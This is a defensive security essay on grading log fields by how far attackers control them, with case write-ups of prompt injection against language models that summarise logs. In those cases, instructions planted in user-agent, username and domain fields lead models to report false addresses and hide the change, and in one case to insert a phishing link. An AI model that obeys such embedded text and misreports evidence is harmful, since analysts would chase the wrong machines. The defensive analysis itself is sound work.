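# Classifying telemetry fields by how far attackers can control them

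## How attacker text reaches security logs and the models that read them

In computer security, telemetry means the records that systems and security sensors produce about events, mainly logs but also traces and metrics. Each record consists of fields, which are named values such as the time of a login or the address it came from. A schema lists the names and types of the fields that a given kind of record may contain. Much of what a defender learns about an intrusion comes from these fields, but an ordinary log does not mark which ones hold the recording system's own measurements and which hold words that the intruder typed.

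Sorting fields into trust tiers supplies that missing mark. A field's trust tier indicates how far an attacker can control its value. The tier helps decide whether a detection rule may rely on the field, how software should encode the value, and how much of it a language model should see. Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch telemetry and respond to intrusions, increasingly face the last decision because they now give logs to language models for triage and summaries. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) names Microsoft Security Copilot and Google's Security AI Workbench among the products that work this way.

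### One login, from sensor to prompt

The record below is invented and is the running example from here on. In it, an outsider without an account tries to log in to the website of the company that owns example.com.

| Field | Invented value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | evt-58213 | The logging software assigns it |
| Sensor timestamp | 2026-10-05 09:14:22 UTC | The web server's clock |
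| Source address | 203.0.113.45 | The network connection |
| X-Forwarded-For | 10.20.0.15 | A header in the client's request |
| URI | /login?next=/payroll | The client's request |
| User agent | Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) | A header in the client's request |
| Attempted username | m.okafor | The client's login attempt |
| Status code | 401 | The server's answer |
| Reverse DNS name of the source | vpn.example.com | A lookup on the source address |

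The URI identifies the page that the client wants. The user agent is the client software's description of itself. Proxies, which are servers between a client and a website, use the X-Forwarded-For header to pass on the original client's address, but any client can put this header in its own request. Status code 401 means that the server refused the request because it lacked a valid login.

The sensor in this case is the web server. Apache, a widely used one, builds each log line from a format string in which short codes stand for values such as the client's address, the time, the request line, the status, and any header the administrator chooses. Debian's copy of the Apache manual describes the user agent as what the browser reports about itself, and warns administrators not to trust the username when the status is 401, because nobody has authenticated yet. So "m.okafor" in the invented record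 shows only that somebody sent that string, not that Okafor made the request.

A server that cleaned up strange requests before logging them would destroy evidence that investigators need. An attempt to smuggle database commands into a URI, for example, shows up in the log because the server recorded the URI as it was received. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) makes the same point about cloud services, arguing that providers are right to record user agents, request parameters and the names of stored files verbatim. This gives attackers an unusually easy way to deliver text. Text planted in a web page or document reaches a victim only if the victim opens it, whereas an attacker's traffic, as Pandey and Bhujang observe, enters the log by design. A single request can carry both the attack and a message to whoever reads about the attack.

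Servers do escape some of what they record, replacing troublesome characters with harmless codes. The manual warns generally that client-supplied text may reach the logs unescaped, but according to Apache's reference page for the logging module, the server has written non-printable characters in request lines and headers as hexadecimal sequences since version 2.0.46. *CVE-2024-47252* (Covener, 2025) reports that, in certain logging configurations, versions up to 2.4.63 insufficiently escaped some values that clients supply while setting up an encrypted connection. Escaping of this kind protects the log's format, but even when flawless it does little to protect a reader who understands English, because English sentences consist of printable characters and stay readable.

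The line goes from the sensor to a parser, which splits it into named fields, and then to a SIEM, the system that collects, parses, stores and searches an organisation's security telemetry. Sources use different formats, which have to be reconciled. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) lists the steps: parse structured and unstructured logs properly, choose one term where one source has "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and synchronise times across zones. These steps make records easier to search, but they can also remove the last hint of where a value came from.

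A server behind a proxy sees only the proxy's address, and a comment in the sample configuration reproduced in Teradata's *Apache Log Configuration* suggests logging the X-Forwarded-For header instead of the source address. A parser that expects an address in that column will then record the header's contents as the source address. Unless the proxy discards any X-Forwarded-For header the client sent, the invented login will appear to come from 10.20.0.15, a private network address, and therefore from inside the company.

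The SIEM may also add derived fields, which it computes or looks up from other fields. One example is the reverse DNS name, which software gets by looking up the source address in the domain name system. Whoever administers the block containing that address chooses the name, and can choose one in a domain they do not own.

The last step is the prompt, the text a language model receives as input. In the simplest design that Pandey and Bhujang tested, software flattens each record into name-and-value pairs and pastes them into the user message, the part of the input that normally holds a person's request. The event ID and the user agent both appear there as ordinary text, separated only by punctuation. A prompt injection occurs when the model follows an instruction in its input data, such as one written into the user agent.

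### Three tiers in outline

An attacker-written field records text the attacker chose. The user agent, the URI and the attempted username are attacker-written, and so is X-Forwarded-For, even though it is supposed to hold an address.

An attacker-influenced field is one whose value the attacker can influence within limits. The source address is the clearest example. An outsider can rent a machine in another country and connect from there, but cannot write a sentence into the field, and needs an address that receives the server's replies for the login attempt to get through. The status code also fits because, although the server sets it, the client can provoke a 404 instead of a 401 by requesting a page that does not exist. DNS queries are more debatable. Pandey and Bhujang classify them as fully attacker-controlled, and an attacker can indeed spell out words in a domain name, but the protocol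 limits the name's length, which is a reason to keep them in the middle tier.

A system-generated field holds a value that the recording system produces itself, like the event ID and the sensor timestamp.

Manivannan and Alharthi divide fields into two classes, provider-derived and client-supplied. That is enough for their purpose, but it leaves no separate class for values like the source address, which the server observes directly but the attacker can change by connecting from elsewhere. All of these placements also assume that the attacker is outside the network and has no account. An attacker who had taken over the web server could write anything into any field it records.

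### Two cases

Tom Neaves, a consultant in the SpiderLabs team at the security company LevelBlue, tested what happens when a model summarises logs containing attacker-written fields. He described two tests in LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, dated 5 September 2025, and withheld a third while he dealt with the vendor. In each test he told a model it was an assistant for security analysts, gave it a log extract and had it summarise the events.

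In the web server test, Neaves put an instruction in the user agent asking the model to replace the source address with a different one and not to mention the change. The model reported the false address and trimmed the user agent, so the instruction did not appear in the summary. The attack also worked when he put the instruction in the URI. In the second test, he used another model and put the instruction in the username of a failed login over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. The summary again gave the address he had asked for.

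LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, published on 29 January 2026, concerns event 4625, the record that Windows writes when a logon fails. Anyone who can reach a Windows machine's logon service can cause one. Neaves had read that usernames were limited to 20 characters, which would leave little room for an instruction, so he tried longer ones. Windows recorded 120 characters intact in the username field and another 120 in the domain field, and he stopped there without finding the limit. He then used the username field to ask the model for a different workstation name and source address, and the domain field to ask it not to mention the change.

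The real event came from a workstation called LEET at 127.0.0.1. The model summarized it as a failed logon to the Administrator account from a workstation called PAYROLL at 1.3.3.7, with no domain specified. The summary kept the real port number and failure code, which made it look accurate. One of its recommendations was to check 1.3.3.7 for known malicious activity, so an analyst who followed it would have investigated the wrong machine. When Neaves told Microsoft about the field lengths, the company decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

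These tests are only existence proofs. Neaves does not name the models, he shows one response per test, and his instructions to the models did not warn that log contents might be hostile. Pandey and Bhujang found that how often such attempts succeed depends heavily on the task and the wording. Still, the tests establish that an attacker can use a field he writes to change how a model's output describes a field he does not write. The log held the correct source address all along, so it would have been right to classify that field as fairly trustworthy, but the summary would still have been wrong.

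LevelBlue's setups were purpose-built, but the security company Tenable found the same path in a product that customers were using. Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud platform, can explain log entries. Tenable's advisory of 19 March 2025, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, gives the User-Agent header as its example of an entry point. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) gives a fuller account. The researchers sent a request to a mock victim's cloud function with an instruction in that header. Google's logging service stored the header, and the assistant, which read raw log entries, included it in its prompt. The injected text began with characters that close the user agent's value in the log's structured format, so that the rest would appear to be outside the field. When the mock victim asked the assistant to explain the entry,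 the answer contained a phishing link.

The victim would have had trouble spotting this, because the interface hid the full log entry unless the user expanded the prompt details. Tenable also suggested that an attacker could make the assistant query the victim's cloud assets and put the results in a link. The researchers based this on the assistant's permissions and did not demonstrate it.

Tenable reported the finding on 19 December 2024, and Google declared it fixed on 5 March 2025. According to the Tenable advisory, Google stopped rendering hyperlinks in the assistant's log summaries, so links now appear as plain text with their addresses visible. This is a sensible fix for the phishing route, but it acts on the output, and Tenable describes no change to which log fields the model reads. If the header still enters the prompt, an attacker could use it to instruct the model to misreport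 an address, as in Neaves's tests, because that instruction doesn't require a link.

### Instructing and misinforming

In both cases, the field contains instructions and the reader follows them. A field can also mislead without instructions, if its value is false and the reader believes it. The invented login record contains no instructions, but a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection might still summarise it as a failed login by M. Okafor from the internal address 10.20.0.15 through the company's VPN gateway, even though the name is unproven and everything else in that summary is false.

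The two harms depend on different properties of a field. To instruct a language model, a field needs text capacity, which is room for freely chosen text given its type, length limit and permitted characters. A user agent has plenty. A field that accepts only a valid numerical address has practically none, but it can still hold the wrong address. Misinforming does not require a language model either, since false values also affect detection rules and dashboards. One attack can do both. Acunetix's entry for CVE-2001-1556, a flaw in Apache, describes unfiltered control characters in logs that could instruct the display to hide requests and show fake source addresses when somebody viewed the file with ordinary Unix tools.

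Neaves's tests also combine an injected instruction with a false statement in the model's output. The obvious remedy is to compare the summary with the record. An analyst who opened event 4625 would have found the true workstation name and the strange username together. This comparison can't reveal a false X-Forwarded-For value, because the summary matches a record that is itself wrong, and only knowing who could have written the field helps.

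Manivannan and Alharthi list the dangers for systems in which a model can act as well as write. The report may adopt the attacker's framing, fabricated evidence may reach an analyst with the authority of a trusted system, and the model may make tool calls outside its assigned investigation. Misinforming fields can cause wrong actions as well as wrong reports. If an automated agent has orders to block the source of suspicious logins and takes that source from X-Forwarded-For, it will block 10.20.0.15, one of the company's own machines, even though nobody injected an instruction.

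## What a trust tier measures

Pandey and Bhujang began their tests by stating an attacker position, the access a classification assumes the attacker has. They assumed an outsider who can send traffic to public services but has no credentials, no access to the internal network and no way to change a log after the SIEM has ingested it. They then listed six text fields that this attacker controls: the user agent, the URI, the request payload, the DNS query, the attempted username and the raw message. The list omits the source address, although this attacker can connect from any rented machine.

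The omission does no harm in a study of prompt injection, because nobody can write an instruction into a numerical address. But a detection engineer who took the list as complete would conclude that the source address is safe to act on. I think the phrase "attacker-controlled" causes the confusion, because it bundles three questions that can have different answers:

1. Who chooses the value, given a stated attacker position?
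2. How much freely chosen text can the field carry?
3. Does the reader rely on the value being true?

How far an attacker can control a field depends on the attacker's position, and more access doesn't always mean more control. An outsider can put any string into the username field of a failed login, while an attacker with one stolen account can put only that account's name into the records of successful logins.

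For software bugs, *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (Lacombe and Bardin, 2025) defines the domain of control as the set of values that an attacker's inputs can give a variable at a particular point in a program. Control is weak if the set has at least two members, and strong if it contains every value the variable could hold. Many log fields meet the first condition but not the second, so a yes or no to "can an attacker control this?" leaves out most of what a defender needs.

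The third question depends on the reader as well as the field. In the login record, "m.okafor" is an accurate copy of what the client submitted, but it is poor evidence of who submitted it. Most log fields accurately record the value supplied, and errors start when a reader assumes that value is true.

### Measuring text capacity

A simple measure of text capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different values, N, that the attacker can cause the system to record in the field:

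$$C = \log_2 N$$

The result is in bits, and each doubling of N adds one. Researchers who study leaks of secret data use the same quantity. *NIFuzz* (2025), a paper on measuring such leaks with automated testing, gives the example of a program with four distinguishable outputs, for which the quantity is log2 4 = 2 bits. In a leak, information flows from a secret to an observer, whereas here it flows from an attacker into a log. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, use the same definition for both flows, with the security levels swapped.

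Lacombe and Bardin also use a logarithm, but they divide it by the logarithm of the number of values the variable could hold, which gives a score between 0 and 1. That would be a bad choice for log fields because it hides differences that counting bits preserves. An attacker who can set a boolean either way would score 1, the same as one who can write anything in a user agent.

ASCII, the basic English character set, has 95 printable characters including the space, so one freely chosen character carries 6.57 bits. Dividing a field's capacity in bits by 6.57 gives the length, in characters, of plain text with the same capacity.

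| Field | Limit on the value | Capacity in bits | Equivalent in plain-text characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 2 values | 1 | 0.2 |
| Port number | 16 bits | 16 | 2.4 |
| IPv4 address | 32 bits | 32 | 4.9 |
| NetBIOS computer name | 15 characters, 86 choices for each | 96 | 15 |
| DNS name | 250 characters plus dots, 37 choices for each | about 1,300 | about 200 |
| User agent | 1,000 characters (assumed), 95 choices for each | about 6,600 | 1,000 |

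NetBIOS is an older Windows naming system. Microsoft's *Naming conventions in Active Directory for computers, domains, sites, and OUs* allows a computer name 1 to 15 characters and rules out nine characters, such as the slash and the colon. The count of 86 allowed characters assumes that every other printable character is permitted, a generous reading of the page. With only letters, digits and hyphens, ignoring case, the capacity drops to 78 bits. Either capacity is too small for a paragraph but large enough for PAYROLL, the false workstation name in Neaves's test.

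The DNS figures come from *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1987), the standard that limits a name to 255 bytes and each label, the part between two dots, to 63. Written with dots, a name has at most 253 characters. *What is the real maximum length of a DNS name?* (Raymond, 2012) explains that the encoding puts a length byte before each label and a zero byte at the end, which together take two more bytes than the dots they replace. The longest name therefore has three dots and 250 other characters, which can carry about 1,300 bits if each is one of 26 letters, ten digits or a hyphen. However, the standard only recommends this character set and permits any 8-bit value in a label, which would raise the figure to about 2,000 bits.

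The user agent has no comparable number. In a mailing-list message, Nottingham (2025) pointed out that HTTP implementations and deployments set their own arbitrary limits on headers, including the lengths of individual values. The 1,000 characters in the table are therefore an assumption, and a team should replace them with the length its own servers accept and its SIEM stores.

Documented limits can also be misleading, because they describe valid values and a log of failures contains many invalid ones. Neaves had read that Windows usernames were limited to 20 characters, which would give a username a capacity of 131 bits, but Windows recorded 120 characters, so the capacity is at least 788 bits.

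An attacker's capacity also adds up across fields and records. Neaves split his request between two fields of one event. A prompt containing 100 failed logons, each with a 15-character workstation name, gives an attacker 1,500 characters. But adding the capacities gives only an upper bound. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that exposes one bit of an untrusted input on its first run and two bits on its second. The user learns two bits in total, not three, because the second run repeats what the first exposed. Likewise, a user agent that appears in 100 records counts only once if it never changes, but the attacker gets the full sum by varying it each time.

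A field with more bits can't necessarily hold more readable text. An IPv6 address has 128 bits, more than a NetBIOS name, but nobody can write a sentence in it. A DNS name that follows the recommended syntax has no spaces, but an attacker can separate words with hyphens, and a language model can presumably still read the result. So a very low capacity is enough to rule out an instruction, but in a high-capacity field, the permitted characters also matter.

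### How the answers come apart

The parser described earlier fills the source address column from the X-Forwarded-For header. If it is changed to reject anything except a valid IPv4 address, the attacker has at most 32 bits, less than five characters of text, and can no longer instruct a model through this column. He can still record 10.20.0.15 and send investigators looking for a compromised machine inside the company. He could mislead them just as badly if he could choose only between his real address and that one, a capacity of a single bit.

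The user agent is the opposite case. It can hold a paragraph of text, but a careful analyst doesn't conclude that a request came from a Windows machine just because the user agent mentions Windows.

Counting the values an attacker can choose doesn't measure how dangerous those values are. Lacombe and Bardin describe two bugs that each let an attacker choose among exactly 40 sizes for an oversized write to memory. In one bug, the sizes are all close to 2^64 bytes, so the program crashes. In the other, the write runs at most 40 bytes past its proper end, with data the attacker supplies, which may be enough to take over the program. Both bugs give the attacker 5.3 bits of control, but when Lacombe and Bardin weight smaller writes as more dangerous, the scores become roughly 0 and 0.084. One could weight source addresses the same way, since a few of the 4.3 billion possible values, such as the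 company's own addresses, would cause most of the damage. The weights would be hard to set, because the dangerous values differ from one company to the next.

Clarkson and Schneider get to a similar split from another direction. They distinguish contamination, where untrusted information reaches an output that is supposed to be trusted, from suppression, where correct information gets lost. Their examples are three faulty versions of a program that should just repeat a trusted input:

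- One version returns the input with the attacker's data attached, which is contamination alone, because the correct answer is still there in full.
- Another scrambles the input with random noise. This is suppression alone, and it doesn't involve an attacker.
- The last scrambles the input with the attacker's data and causes both.

A login record with a correct source address and a strange user agent resembles the version with data attached. If the X-Forwarded-For header has replaced the source address, the record is closer to the last version, because the true address is gone. Clarkson and Schneider count contamination as damage even when the user could filter it out. Neaves's tests showed that this rule suits language models rather well, though it might seem harsh.

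### From the answers to a tier

The following procedure assigns one of the three tiers to a field.

1. State the attacker position, and look at the field as the SIEM stores it after parsing.
2. Imagine two requests that arrive at the same moment and differ in anything the attacker can vary, including their content and the machine they come from. If the recorded value would be the same for both, the field is system-generated.
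3. If the value could differ, find out what limits it. Where the system stores roughly what the attacker sent, the field is attacker-written. Where the attacker can only choose among values that a protocol, a validating parser or the server's own logic allows, it is attacker-influenced.
4. If nobody knows how the field gets its value, treat it as attacker-written.

Without the "same moment" condition in step 2, the system-generated tier would be almost empty. An attacker decides when to send a request, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so he would count as having about 16 bits of control over the timestamp, as much as over a port number. He can pick an hour when logins look ordinary, but he can't make the clock wrong, which is what matters to a defender.

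Some fields combine data from different sources. The raw message, for example, contains the server's timestamp and the client's user agent in one string, so it has to take the tier of its least trustworthy part.

We apply the procedure to the login record, with an outsider who has no account as the attacker and no proxy in front of the server. To calculate the capacities, we assume 1,000 characters for the URI and each header, 100 characters for the username, and eight status codes that the outsider can trigger.

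| Field | Tier | Capacity in bits | What a reader might believe | Can the outsider make it false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event ID | System-generated | 0 | The ID identifies this record | No |
| Sensor timestamp | System-generated | 0 | The request arrived at 09:14:22 | No |
| Source address | Attacker-influenced | up to 32 | The person responsible is at this address | Yes, by connecting through another machine |
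| X-Forwarded-For | Attacker-written | about 6,600 | The request began at 10.20.0.15 | Yes |
| URI | Attacker-written | about 6,600 | The visitor was after the payroll page | Yes |
| User agent | Attacker-written | about 6,600 | The client runs on Windows | Yes |
| Attempted username | Attacker-written | about 660 | Okafor tried to log in | Yes |
| Status code | Attacker-influenced | 3 | The server refused the login | No |
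| Reverse DNS name | Attacker-influenced | up to about 1,300 | The address belongs to example.com | Yes, if he can set the name |

The fourth column matters because the answer depends on what the reader concludes from the field. The source address gets a "no" if the reader concludes only that the server's connection came from 203.0.113.45, since the login attempt needed an address that could receive replies. The "yes" applies to the broader claim about where the person is.

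Step 4 defaults to distrust because wrongly trusting a field is harder to notice than wrongly distrusting one. When a team wrongly distrusts a field, a rule stops working or a summary lacks a useful detail, and someone eventually complains, but nobody complains about a wrongly trusted field until an attacker uses it. Security engineers call this the fail-safe principle, which course slides from UC Riverside trace to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. The same default should cover any field that first appears after a software update. It should also apply to the truth of a field's value as well as to its text, so that nothing relies on an unknown field.

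This default will mark too many fields. Lacombe and Bardin describe the same weakness in taint analysis, a technique that tags input data and follows the tags through a program. An untagged variable is certainly free of attacker control, but a tagged one may be free of it too. For example, if a program checks that a tagged number is at least zero and then that it is at most zero, the number keeps its tag even though it can only be zero. So a team can lift the default from a field by showing either that nothing the client sends reaches the field or that whatever does reach it passes through a strict limit.

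### One scale or two marks

The procedure never uses the third question, whether a reader relies on the value, because the answer depends on the reader and a tier describes the field. A single scale may therefore be the wrong design, and perhaps each field should have separate marks for text capacity and for truthfulness.

The reasons for using one scale are mostly practical. An organisation may have hundreds of fields to classify, and people can remember three labels and apply them quickly. The answers also tend to correlate. In the login record, all four attacker-written fields have plenty of room for text and support a belief that the outsider can make false, while both system-generated fields have no room for text and support a sound belief. A truthfulness mark is also harder to assign than a tier, since somebody has to write down the claim it applies to, and two engineers could reasonably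 pick different claims for the same field. A bare "true" next to the source address might do more harm than no mark.

The agreement breaks down in the middle tier. Its three fields in the login record have three different profiles:

- The status code has almost no room for text and is true.
- The source address has almost no room for text and can mislead.
- The reverse DNS name has room for a long sentence and can mislead.

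The nine fields are a small sample from an invented record, and I chose them to illustrate the tiers, but the pattern follows from step 3, which groups together all values that have any limit, however loose. DNS queries are the clearest example. Their length limit of about 1,300 bits leaves as much capacity as a 200-character user agent, so it is a weak reason to keep them in the middle tier. Pandey and Bhujang had good reason to count DNS queries as attacker-controlled in a study of what models read.

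Separate marks for text capacity and truthfulness would also fit the decisions teams make. Text capacity matters most when deciding what a model may see, and truthfulness when deciding what a rule may act on. With a single scale, a cautious team might hide the source address from its model, although a validated address can't carry instructions and is often the most useful evidence in the record. A less cautious team might let an automated system block whatever address appears there, even a forged one.

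The two marks seem worth having, with the tier kept as a first sort and a convenient name. They add less work than it sounds, because the top and bottom tiers usually imply both marks and only the middle tier needs a field-by-field judgement. The marks should apply to the stored field, not the header it came from. For example, validating an X-Forwarded-For address removes nearly all of its capacity to carry text but doesn't make the address more likely to be true. A team that can manage only one scale should treat middle-tier names as attacker-written whenever a language model will read them, and should not treat any middle-tier value as proof of who or where the attacker is.

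## Existing log formats and scales that mark how far a value can be trusted

Programmers and forensic examiners were marking how far to trust logged values long before language models were used to read logs. Some of their schemes record who supplied a value, and others grade how hard it is to fake or change. None of them covers both how much text a field can hold and whether its value is true, but a team can still reuse the marks if it knows what each one guarantees.

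### Names that only the recorder may use

The systemd journal collects logs on many Linux machines. Any program can send it an entry made of named fields, and can invent new field names. The journal adds its own fields, whose names start with an underscore. The systemd manual calls these "trusted fields" because client code cannot alter them. For instance, a program can put any process ID in SYSLOG_PID, but the journal records in _PID the ID it observed, so the two fields differ if the program gave a false ID. According to the manual, the journal does not validate fields without the underscore.

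The underscore shows how a value got into the record, not who chose it. The field _CMDLINE holds the command line of the process that sent the entry. A program can't supply a false _CMDLINE in its message, but whoever started the program chose the arguments, and a running Linux process can overwrite its own command line. It can also change _COMM by renaming itself, though that field holds only 15 characters. So if the attacker has an account on the machine, _CMDLINE is attacker-written despite its underscore. An outsider without an account normally can't influence its value, unless a service passes part of the outsider's request to another program as an argument.

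Even the numeric fields can identify the wrong process. When a service starts a second process and the journal collects the output of both through one connection, the journal records the process, user and group IDs of the parent that opened the connection. Those IDs are genuine, but the second process may have written the message.

A missing underscore isn't conclusive either. A program running as root can make the journal describe another process, and the journal itself then adds unprefixed fields such as OBJECT_UID and OBJECT_CMDLINE. A team that treats every unprefixed field as client text will wrongly distrust these, but that is less harmful than wrongly trusting a field. Other unprefixed fields do warrant distrust. DOCUMENTATION, for example, holds a web address supplied by the client. According to the manual, tools such as journalctl, the standard journal viewer, turn it into a hyperlink.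 A client could therefore show an analyst a phishing link without the prompt injection that Tenable's researchers needed.

Email has a harder version of the problem, because a message passes through servers that belong to different organisations. The receiving organisation's server checks whether a message came from the domain it names, and writes the result in a header called Authentication-Results for spam filters and mail programs to read. But a sender can forge that header, with a passing result and the recipient's own domain listed as the checker. Kucherawy's *Authentication-Results Header Field*, the internet standard for the header, therefore requires a mail server to delete any copy that names a checker inside its trust boundary, unless the copy came directly from another trusted server. The server then adds its own result.

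The mark in this scheme is the checker's name, which can be trusted only if the border server removes forged headers. Kucherawy points out that deleting every incoming copy of the header, the simplest method, would also discard results from outside checkers that the organisation trusts, and could invalidate signatures that cover the header. The standard deliberately leaves "trust boundary" undefined so that each organisation can draw its own. It also advises that mail programs ignore the header until an administrator has confirmed that the border server removes forgeries, and that any list of trusted servers start out empty. The same default of distrust suits unknown log fields.

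The rule also applies to X-Forwarded-For. If a proxy replaces the value the client sent with the source address of the connection, the header changes from attacker-written to attacker-influenced.

A genuine pass is still weak evidence that the sender is honest. In Kucherawy's example, an attacker registers examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and signs mail from it correctly. The header then accurately reports a pass for a domain meant to deceive. A result can also imply more than the check established. SPF, which checks whether a server may send mail for a domain, does not authenticate the part of the address before the @ sign, so Kucherawy advises servers not to include that part in the result.

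### Encoding by origin in the Linux audit log

The Linux kernel's audit system writes events such as file openings as lines of text. In the kernel patch *AUDIT*, Woodhouse (2005) pointed out that a filename could contain a line break followed by a fake audit entry. He added a separate function for logging strings that come from outside the kernel, and used it for filenames. According to a comment by Grubb in a later version of the code, if the string contains a control character, an unprintable character, a double quote or a space, the kernel writes the whole string in hexadecimal, two digits per character. Otherwise it writes the string as it is, between double quotes.

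A file called `payroll.txt` therefore appears as `"payroll.txt"`, and one called `my report` appears as `6D79207265706F7274`. An investigator can convert the digits back, so no evidence is lost, and the attacker can no longer start a new line in the log.

Developers mark whether a value can be trusted by choosing which function logs it, so one forgetful developer can leave a hole, and several did. Smalley, in *AUDIT*, fixed remaining places where SELinux, the kernel's access-control module, logged untrusted strings directly. Paris, in *IMA*, converted another kernel component's logging calls in the same way, saying only that this "should make audit log injection harder". The function for untrusted strings also had a fault. The audit daemon, which receives the records, treated a zero byte as the end of a record, so an untrusted string containing one could cut off whatever followed. Trmac changed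 the function to copy only the part of the string before the first zero byte.

The test in Trmac's patch leaves 93 characters unencoded. These include every letter and the hyphen, so a filename can still hold a readable sentence. Hexadecimal encoding doesn't limit what text a value can carry either, because it is reversible. Like Apache's escaping, the scheme protects the log's format but not a reader who follows instructions in the logged text, so encoding text for a language model is a separate problem.

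The mark is also easy to lose. Encoded strings and ordinary numbers both appear without quotation marks, so a parser has to know which fields may be encoded. If it decodes the filename and stores it as a normal string, the SIEM keeps the attacker's text but loses the kernel's only indication of where that text came from.

### A mark for forged addresses

The schemes so far deal with where a value came from. Debar et al. (2007), in *The Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format (IDMEF)*, tried to record whether it was true. IDMEF is a common format for alerts from intrusion detectors. Each source in an alert has a "spoofed" attribute, which is "yes" if the detector believes the source is a decoy, "no" if it believes the source is real, and "unknown" (the default) if it can't tell. Targets have a similar "decoy" attribute.

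This resembles the truthfulness mark proposed earlier, and starting from "unknown" is sensible. But the mark reflects only what the detector can determine, and the specification doesn't make clear which claim it applies to. In the invented login, a detector could reasonably mark 203.0.113.45 "no", even if the attacker rented that machine to hide his location. The specification describes a spoofed source as a false address used to hide an attack's real origin, so two vendors could label this login differently and both defend their choice.

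The mark is also too coarse, because a source in IDMEF can include a user and a process as well as an address, and one attribute covers them all. A detector that recorded the user m.okafor and the address 203.0.113.45 together could not record that it had confirmed only the address.

### Grading evidence by how hard it is to tamper with

Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, criticized investigators and courts for relying on computer records without estimating the records' uncertainty. This uncertainty can rarely be calculated exactly, so Casey proposed a rough scale from C0 to C6.

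| Level | Casey's label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Erroneous or incorrect | The evidence contradicts known facts | Files that look like the suspect's but came from a website's script |
| C1 | Highly uncertain | The evidence is highly questionable | A log with missing entries |
| C2 | Somewhat uncertain | There is one source, without protection against tampering | A standard syslog entry on its own |
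| C3 | Possible | Tampering is harder, but the evidence is too thin or has unexplained inconsistencies | Unix login records that only root can change |
| C4 | Probable | The source has protection, or several independent unprotected sources agree | A cryptographically signed syslog entry |
| C5 | Almost certain | Several independent protected sources agree, with small uncertainties | Address, account and telephone records that all lead to one house |
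| C6 | Certain | The evidence is tamper-proof and unquestionable | None at the time |

Syslog, the traditional Unix logging system, deserves its C2 rating because, on the systems Casey describes, any local user could usually submit a message, and the logging program kept whatever timestamp the message already had. Casey demonstrated this by inserting a fake printer error dated 13 April among entries from 6 May. A user could fake every part of an entry this way except the machine's name. The systemd journal addresses the timestamp problem by storing the client's timestamp in one field and its own time of receipt in another.

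An examiner assigns the level after a crime, considering what the offender did. The same source address drops to C1 if there are signs that the offender used a proxy. A team, by contrast, has to assign a trust tier before any incident and apply it to every record of a given type.

The bigger difference is that Casey's conditions are mostly about tampering with records, while an attacker-written field is a problem even in a record that nobody has altered. As a single line in an unprotected access log, the invented login would be C2, including both the event ID and the user agent. If the server signed the line, the whole line would rise to C4, even though the outsider wrote the user agent before the server signed it.

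Casey's scale survives this objection because its levels apply to data, not to conclusions. A signed entry is good evidence that the client sent a certain user agent, but it is no evidence that the client runs Windows. A team that imported the levels into a SIEM and treated C4 as "safe to believe" would ignore that distinction.

Corroboration needs the same care, because two logs can agree without being independent. A firewall log and a web server log would both show 10.20.0.15 if they had both copied it from the X-Forwarded-For header. Casey notes that even independent sources may confirm only that an address took part in an attack, not that the attack began there. In one intrusion case, officers took a warrant to a suspected hacker's home in California and found that the computer had been compromised and its owner was innocent.

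Casey also gives evidence that system-generated values may be inaccurate. Of 355 computers on a university network, four had clocks more than six years slow and another was over a year slow. The sensor timestamp in the login record may therefore be wrong even though an outsider can't alter it.

### Grading signals by how hard they are to avoid

*Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives detection engineers a scale for scoring observables, which are events on a network or system that a defender can see. The score reflects robustness, which the Center defines as the effort an adversary needs to evade a detection rule.

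| Level | What the observable depends on |
|---|---|
| 5 | The technique or sub-technique itself |
| 4 | Some ways of carrying out the technique |
| 3 | Tools that already exist on the target, or activity inside the boundary |
| 2 | Tools that the attacker brings, or activity outside the boundary |
| 1 | Ephemeral values, which are trivial to change |

A second dimension records where the sensor gets its data. The columns are application, user mode and kernel mode for events on a computer, and payload and header for network traffic. The kernel matters because forcing an attacker to interact with it directly makes evasion harder.

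A rule that looks for one file hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, shows how the scoring works. A hash is an ephemeral value, so the observable is at level 1. Under the formula in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables*, a rule X with a single observable O has

$$R(X) = R(O)$$

and so the rule also scores 1. The attacker can defeat it by recompiling his program. When a rule has several observables, the score comes from the lowest level that the attacker could evade and still succeed. It follows that requiring both a level 5 event and a particular hash would bring the rule back down to 1, because changing the hash would be enough to escape it.

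*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), the newest work on the project, comes closest to a ready-made table of how far each field can be trusted. It describes a scoring dictionary that assigns standard values to telemetry sources and fields, so that software can grade a rule without an analyst judging each observable. Each observable gets one score for robustness and another for precision, which is how well it separates malicious activity from normal activity. A team could start its own classification from such a dictionary, and Feffer already calls filenames, hashes and command-line arguments "attacker-controlled".

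Those examples show why a robustness score can't replace a text capacity mark. An attacker can easily change all of them, but a filename or a command line can hold a sentence. He can change a hash only by changing the file, and he has no practical way to make the new hash spell anything. A team that hid every level 1 value from its language model would lose the hash, which is one of the more useful items for looking up known malware, and hiding it would not protect the model from injected instructions.

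High scores can mislead in the opposite direction. Feffer describes several ways to create a scheduled task in Windows, including PowerShell, the schtasks.exe program and a direct change to the Registry. An attacker can switch between these but can't get a scheduled task without creating one, so the task's creation may be a robust signal for a detection rule. He still chooses the task's name, however. Scores and tiers therefore have to refer to individual fields, because a good score for an event doesn't measure how far the strings inside it can be trusted.

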